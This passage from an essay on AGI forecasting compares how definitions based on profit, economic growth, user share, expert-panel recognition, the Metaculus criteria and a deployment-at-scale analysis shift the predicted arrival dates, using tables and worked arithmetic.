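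| A developer gives AGI away | Never met | Possibly met, late | Met if employers use it | Met, perhaps quickly |
| Competition drives AGI's price down to its cost | Late or never | Possibly met | Met | Met |
| Cheap fusion power causes a boom | Not met | Met, wrongly | Not met | Not met |

Alphabet, which makes most of its money from advertising, earned about $100 billion in 2024. A developer could earn as much with an AI that only chose advertisements. The reported 2023 terms would rule out such a product because they also required the system to outperform people at most valuable work. Profit on its own is a poor definition of AGI, but it can work as a second condition that shows customers want the system.

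Adding a second condition to a profit requirement cannot help when the AGI is free. If a charity released an AGI for anyone to download, hospitals and schools might rely on it within a few years while the charity earned nothing. A rule that required profit would imply that AGI had not arrived, even though it would be more widely used than if the charity had charged for it. One could count the profits of everyone who uses the system, but that test would be very hard to apply because a bank's accounts, for example, do not separate the profit due to AGI from the rest.

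Price competition is the most likely of the four. Several companies already sell models of similar ability, and if three of them reached AGI within months of each other, each would have to cut prices to keep its customers. If together they sold $1 trillion of AGI services a year and kept 3 percent as profit, each would make $10 billion a year and need ten years to reach $100 billion. Customers would get nearly all the benefit, but that is no reason to date AGI's arrival later. A revenue threshold would work better here, though it would still miss the charity.

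The fusion case shows why a growth threshold needs some way of attributing the growth. China's economy grew by 10 percent or more in every year from 2003 to 2007 because of investment, exports and migration to the cities. If the whole world grew that fast in the 2030s, during a building boom and with both AGI and fusion in use, economists could disagree for decades about how much AGI contributed, as they have about computers.

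### Compared with counting users

A threshold based on a share of users or a share of work requires someone to decide first which systems are AGI. A profit or growth threshold appears to avoid that dispute, since accountants and statisticians can apply it without testing a model, and this is much of its appeal in a contract. But a narrow product could meet the profit threshold, and a fusion boom could meet the growth threshold, without AGI. Adding a test of ability to exclude such cases would reopen the dispute over which systems are AGI.

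Profits are the easiest of the four to measure if the developer sells little besides AI and publishes audited accounts. OpenAI had not published any by June 2026, when O'Brien reported that it had yet to disclose how much money it was making. Google's accounts combine AI with advertising and many other businesses. Counting users is harder than it looks, but one survey can cover every developer's products.

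User shares will usually change first, since an upgrade to a popular chatbot can raise them overnight. The share of work done by AI would follow as employers reorganized, and a profit total would take years to accumulate. Economic growth would probably respond last, and statisticians revise growth figures for years afterwards. A trade union that wanted time to prepare should therefore not wait for growth, but a historian studying when AGI changed the world could reasonably ignore user shares.

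Manipulation is mainly a risk when the people who produce the number also gain from it. A developer can raise its user count with free accounts and shift its profits between years. If it buys $60 billion of chips and spreads the cost over three years, it records an expense of $20 billion a year. Spreading the cost over six years halves that expense and raises profit by $10 billion in each of the first three years. The difference disappears by the sixth year, so a long-run total is safer than an annual figure, but three years is long enough to trigger a clause. No company could manipulate the growth of the world economy in this way, which makes Nadella's benchmark better than all the others on this point.

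## How the definition changes the forecast date

On 8 October 2026, the investor Nathan Benaich published the *State of AI Report 2026*, with nine predictions for the following twelve months. The last, "AGI 2027," is the only one without a definition, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can anyone grade the AGI 2027 forecast?").

The report grades its predictions every year, and it marked two of last year's ten right, five partly right and three wrong. It counts a prediction with several conditions as right only if all of them are met, but "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check. If Huang's post in September was correct, the prediction had come true before Benaich published it. Under LEAP's definition, which requires a system on sale that outperforms most professionals in every desk job, the prediction would fail if the best model of 2027 still edited video poorly.

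Most forecasters do name an event. Their dates run from 2027 to 2116, and part of that range comes from the events they chose.

### Fifty-fifty by 2057

LEAP's 2050 date is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gives that an 80 percent chance. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also give 80 percent, and their median year is 2047.

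The remaining 20 percent covers futures in which the panel doesn't agree before 2100. Multiplying by 0.8 takes them into account:

| Year | Chance, if agreement comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25 percent | 20 percent |
| 2050 | 50 percent | 40 percent |
| 2065 | 75 percent | 60 percent |

The overall chance reaches 50 percent around 2057, about halfway between 2050 and 2065. Saying that experts give AGI a 50 percent chance by 2050 therefore puts the date about seven years too early.

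The 2057 figure is approximate, partly because it assumes the chance rises at a constant rate between the two years. The institute also took the median of each answer separately, so the 80 percent and 2050 figures may come from different people. For an expert who gives AGI only a 40 percent chance of arriving before 2100, the chance doesn't reach 50 percent this century, but that expert's conditional year still counts as much as anyone else's.

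Because the question is about a vote, a panelist also has to estimate how likely the panel is to be wrong. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal gives an example based on an earlier LEAP question about whether AI progress by 2030 would be "rapid". Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23 percent chance. If it happens, the panel has a 90 percent chance of recognizing it, and if it doesn't, a 20 percent chance of announcing it anyway. The chance that the panel announces rapid progress is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36 percent, compared with the 23 percent chance the panelist gives to rapid progress itself.

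False alarms affect a forecast most when the event is unlikely, as AGI is in the next few years. Given Huang's and Brockman's statements, a premature announcement is plausible. But LEAP's panelists may be more cautious than chief executives and recognize AGI years late, so relying on their vote could make the forecast date earlier or later.

### Old by the time it closed

The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and one of its other forecasts was nearly met before it closed. That forecast was for the longest 80 percent time horizon on software tasks measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster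 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours.

The median expert also expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, so even if the horizon doubled only once a year, a model would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027.

This suggests that the panel would give an earlier date for AGI if asked again, but not how much earlier. METR's tasks are mostly in software, whereas LEAP's definition covers every desk occupation. A model that can work for eight hours on code could still be a poor negotiator.

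In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panelist who writes about AGI, found the same kind of error in other forecasts. He had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected less. The score was 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

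Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. So the recent record is a good reason to bring forward dates that depend on what systems can do, but a weaker reason to bring forward those that depend on economic growth or lost jobs.

LEAP's other answers suggest that AI could have large effects before it meets the panel's definition of AGI. In the same wave, experts rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, they gave a 24 percent chance to level 9, which includes agriculture, and 11 percent to level 10, where Silver puts the rise of humans. Together, these amount to a 35 percent chance of an impact at least as great as agriculture's by 2040, compared with a 20 percent chance of recognized AGI by 2039. The comparison is loose because the first figure is an average and the second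 comes from medians. Still, a system could plausibly transform the world while failing in a few desk occupations.

### The 69-year gap

The best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, gave a median forecast of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labor. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". If so, the 69 years between the dates would be the surveyed researchers' estimate of how long deployment takes.

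The survey's wording does not support this. AI Impacts, which ran it, defines full automation of labor as the point when, for any occupation, "machines could be built" to do it better and more cheaply than people. The machines don't have to be in use, and the survey told respondents to ignore adoption in both questions.

The gap is better understood as a framing effect, in which people answered very differently when asked about occupations instead of tasks. Different respondents answered the two questions, so few if any contradicted themselves. Some respondents may have counted adoption anyway, but nobody knows how many.

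The gap is also too unstable to measure deployment time. According to Sarma and colleagues, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. This shrank the gap from 104 years to 69, but nothing happened in 2023 that could have cut 35 years from the time it takes to get machines into workplaces. A reader who added 69 years to a forecast of AGI in 2030 would wrongly expect full automation in 2099.

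The form of the question also affects the forecast date. The survey asked some people for the year by which a milestone had a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences can shift the date by 10 to 15 years, even under the same definition. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the questions on tasks and occupations, since both are about feasibility, and recommends reporting two points instead of one median. The result is a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103, which summarizes the researchers' answers more fairly than the single year 2047.

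Todd also cites a newer survey, from December 2024, in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem as difficult as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem came in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. Researchers who answered either survey may well give a different date for HLMI today.

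### Metaculus and the model car

Forecasters on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, expect AGI much sooner. In mid-2026 their median date for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, with a quarter of the probability before late March 2028 and a quarter after October 2036. In 2020 the median was 50 years away. By February 2026 it was 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

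The forecast event occurs when someone has "devised, tested, and publicly announced" a single system that meets four conditions. The system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to expose it as a machine. It must also assemble a complicated model car from the instructions, do well in every subject of a broad examination, and solve nearly all of a set of programming problems like those in job interviews. Manifold's market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies these criteria.

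None of these conditions requires a customer. A company could meet them with a system that cost $10,000 an hour and was never released, provided it announced the result. The model car condition does, however, require a robot, which LEAP's definition does not. The conditions also leave out most of what makes office work difficult, such as keeping a project going for six months, so a system that passed might still be unable to replace an office manager. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, calls the definition "not great".

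Metaculus also has an easier question about a "weakly general" system, whose tests include an old Atari game. Its median was 3 September 2027. So two definitions on the same website produce forecasts more than three years apart.

Manifold's market has shown an expected year of 2036 under the same criteria as the harder Metaculus question. It had few traders, and they may have disagreed with Metaculus, but an expected year is also an average rather than a median. Suppose someone thinks 2028, 2030, 2032 and 2060 are equally likely. The median is 2031, halfway between the middle two, while the average is 2037.5 because one very late date pulls it up. Forecasts of AGI nearly always include some chance of a very late date, so averages will usually be later than medians even when people agree.

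*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives an earlier date for an even narrower event. It forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. It defines this as roughly the point when an AI company would rather replace its human researchers with AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This concerns one occupation at one company, which needn't sell anything, so someone could accept the forecast and still expect no AGI on the market, in LEAP's sense, for many years.

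### Deployed at scale by 2043

The forecast that gives the most weight to deployment is also the most pessimistic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for the Open Philanthropy contest. They took the contest's question to mean that by 2043 the systems must "already exist and be deployed at scale". They listed ten things that would have to happen, estimated the probability of each given the ones before it, and multiplied the probabilities.

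| What has to happen | Chance, given the rows above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| AGIs learn faster than people | 40 percent | 24 percent |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16 percent | 3.8 percent |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60 percent | 2.3 percent |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46 percent | 1.1 percent |
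| Regulation does not derail it | 70 percent | 0.74 percent |
| AI itself causes no delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90 percent | 0.67 percent |
| War does not derail it | 70 percent | 0.47 percent |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90 percent | 0.42 percent |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95 percent | 0.40 percent |

After the two software steps, the chance is 24 percent, which is roughly an estimate of whether AGI will exist in a laboratory, regardless of cost. Requiring a price of $25 an hour cuts this to 3.8 percent. The other seven steps reduce it to 0.4 percent, a sixtieth of the figure for software alone. Despite this low estimate, Sanders, who worked at OpenAI, and Allyn-Feuer, who ran AI products at the drug company GSK, called themselves "so bullish on AI" that they had invested their careers in it.

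Their reading goes beyond the question's wording, which asks whether someone will develop AI that "can" be trained to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost. A developer with such a system but only enough chips for 10,000 copies would meet that wording and fail the step on chips and power. They defend this reading on the grounds that the contest was about threats to humanity's survival. An AI needs to design a lethal virus only once, so its hourly cost and its skill at ordinary tasks such as accounting don't matter. Since the contest's definition did mention cost and ordinary tasks, they infer that the judges were worried about AIs doing ordinary work in bulk, which requires many of them.

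That is a reasonable inference, but the contest was also open to essays on related concepts such as human-level AI, and its judges may well have been worried about the virus too. The judges' estimates for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10 to 45 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believed that they and the judges were forecasting the same event, but part of their disagreement may only have been over how to define it.

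A straight line between LEAP's 20 percent for 2039 and its 40 percent for 2050 gives about 27 percent for 2043. LEAP doesn't require robots or large numbers of chips, so the best comparison in the table is the 3.8 percent after the third row. Changing the definition therefore raises the forecast from 0.4 to 3.8 percent, leaving a sevenfold difference. Some of that difference comes from price, since LEAP allows five times the cost of human labor. Most of the rest is probably real disagreement, made larger by three years of rapid progress between the two forecasts.

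The cost step is the most doubtful of the ten. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the hardware of 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the human brain and would improve at most 100-fold within 15 years. That would still leave computers about 1,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, so AGI could cost less than $25 an hour only if it needed much less computation than a brain does. Their estimate of the computation AGI would need allowed for this, with a range that extended 10,000-fold in either direction. But today's models already do some professional work for a few dollars a task, which suggests that at least some expert work needs far less computation than they feared.

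### The trouble with multiplying

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds." If each of ten steps has an 80 percent chance, the chance that all of them happen is 11 percent, and at 90 percent each it is only 35 percent. Someone who divided the same future into five steps might well get a higher probability without being any more optimistic.

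Multiplying the chances is correct if each number is the chance of a step given that all the earlier ones succeeded, but people find such numbers hard to estimate. Suppose AI is equally likely to be an easy problem or a hard one, and that each of four steps has an 80 percent chance of success if it is easy and 20 percent if it is hard. Considered separately, each step has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying gives 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. The right answer is the average of 0.8⁴ and 0.2⁴, or about 21 percent. Each success is evidence that the problem is easy, so the chance of success should rise with each step, from 50 percent to 68, 76 and then 79 percent.

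Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they made this kind of adjustment. For example, they assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today. They also argue that success makes some later steps less likely, because if America had invented AGI, rivals who feared ruin would be more likely to start a war and governments facing mass unemployment would be more likely to regulate. This is a good reply to the charge that every correction should raise the total, but the size of the corrections is harder to judge because readers see only the final numbers.

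A list of steps also goes wrong if one of them isn't necessary. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they kept the steps general to avoid this, and most of them are. The requirement that AGIs learn faster than people is more questionable. They included it because many human skills take decades to learn, which leaves little time before 2043. But a system that needed ten years to become a good surgeon could start in 2032, finish in 2042 and then be copied without retraining. If learning at human speed is enough, their 40 percent estimate for this step should be higher. Removing the step would raise the final probability only from 0.4 to 1 percent, so this objection alone doesn't make AGI likely by 2043.

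### Forecasts of use

LEAP has also asked directly about adoption. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the first waves, in 2025, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18 percent of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4.1 percent in November 2024. The public's median prediction was 10 percent. According to Todd, most panelists expected about 4 percent by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7 percent.

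The panel's forecast for 2025 was too low, but its forecast for 2030 may still be right. If the share of work hours assisted by AI follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, rising from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 18 percent in mid-2030 requires a growth rate (k) of about 0.29 per year. That curve reaches roughly 5.6 percent at the end of 2025, which almost exactly matches the actual figure. If the same curve continued, AI would assist with half of all work hours by about the end of 2035.

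That is about 15 years before LEAP's conditional median for AGI. On these figures, AI that falls short of LEAP's definition would already be helping with most work when the first system met it. Widespread use could therefore come before AGI, although people tend to imagine that AGI will be invented first and spread afterwards. A person still works each assisted hour, so a forecast of assisted hours is little guide to when employers will need fewer people.

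Economic forecasts are more cautious still. For a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, the forecasting researcher Tetlock and several co-authors (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI's abilities by 2030 but US economic growth of only 2.5 percent a year, about half a percentage point above usual medium-term projections. The same people could easily give an early date for AGI but a late one for a threshold based on national statistics.

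Metaculus users' median forecasts for five years after AGI arrives are world economic growth of 7.4 percent a year and 39.7 percent of Americans in work, compared with about 60 percent today. Only about 30 people answered each question, so the forecasts deserve little weight. But if they were right and AGI came in November 2030, a third of American jobs would be gone by late 2035, and Nadella's benchmark of 10 percent growth would still not have been met.

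### Comparing two dates

The events behind the main forecasts differ in several ways at once:

| Event | Forecast made | Date | Must be on sale? | Price limit | Physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | No | None stated | No |
| General AI on Metaculus | Mid-2026 | 2030 | No | None | One model car |
| AGI that LEAP's panel recognizes | Spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | Yes | Five times human cost | No |
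| HLMI | 2023 | 2047 | No | Cheaper than people | Yes |
| Full automation of labor | 2023 | 2116 | No | Cheaper than people | Yes |
| AGI deployed at scale | 2023 | 0.4 percent chance by 2043 | Yes, and in wide use | $25 an hour | Yes |

Besides how the event is defined, a reader needs to know when the forecast was made, who will decide whether the event has happened, whether the date is a median or an average, and what the forecaster assumed, which is easy to miss. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. According to AI Impacts, the survey's dates for HLMI assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included the risks of war, pandemic, depression, regulation and AI-caused delay in their forecast, and estimated only a 38 percent chance that progress would stay on course through all five. A major war in the 2030s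 would therefore make their event less likely, whereas the HLMI forecast would no longer apply.

It also helps to compare probabilities for about the same year instead of medians. Metaculus forecasters gave a 75 percent chance of their general AI by October 2036, while LEAP's experts gave about 20 percent for theirs by 2039. To hold both views, a person would have to think that, if a system passed the four Metaculus tests by 2036, there was at most a 27 percent chance (0.20 / 0.75) that LEAP's panel would recognize AGI by 2039. This is defensible, since answering examination questions and building a model car are far less demanding than outdoing nine in ten professionals in every desk job.

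However, the two forecasts come mostly from different people, who may disagree about AI as well as about definitions. LEAP can separate these two kinds of disagreement because its panelists all answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference between economists and computer scientists, although economists are often thought to be more skeptical about AI. It compared its groups of experts in 408 ways, and only 32 of the comparisons (7.8 percent) were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5 percent. So when an economist and a computer scientist publicly give very different dates, they may be forecasting different events.

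Experts still disagree widely, even when they answer the same question. In 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most optimistic quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least an 81 percent chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 30 percent or less. The question didn't involve a definition of AGI, and the pessimists were wrong about how fast AI would improve at mathematics.

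Better short-term forecasting may not lead forecasters to agree on long-term dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group who typically expected HLMI by 2040, and whose median forecasts for benchmarks in AI research mostly proved accurate. Someone who expected HLMI in 2070 could have predicted the same scores but would disagree with the group about what those scores imply for work that no benchmark covers.

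At the end of 2026, much of this disagreement is over whether AI's progress in AI research will carry over to other jobs. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR estimate that Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as AI did historically, with perhaps 80 percent of the speedup due to AI. If faster research soon produces systems that can learn any desk job, LEAP's forecast of 2050 is decades too late. But if AI research is unusually easy to automate because computers can check so many of the results, a company might replace all its researchers in 2027 and still need people to run its payroll in 2040.
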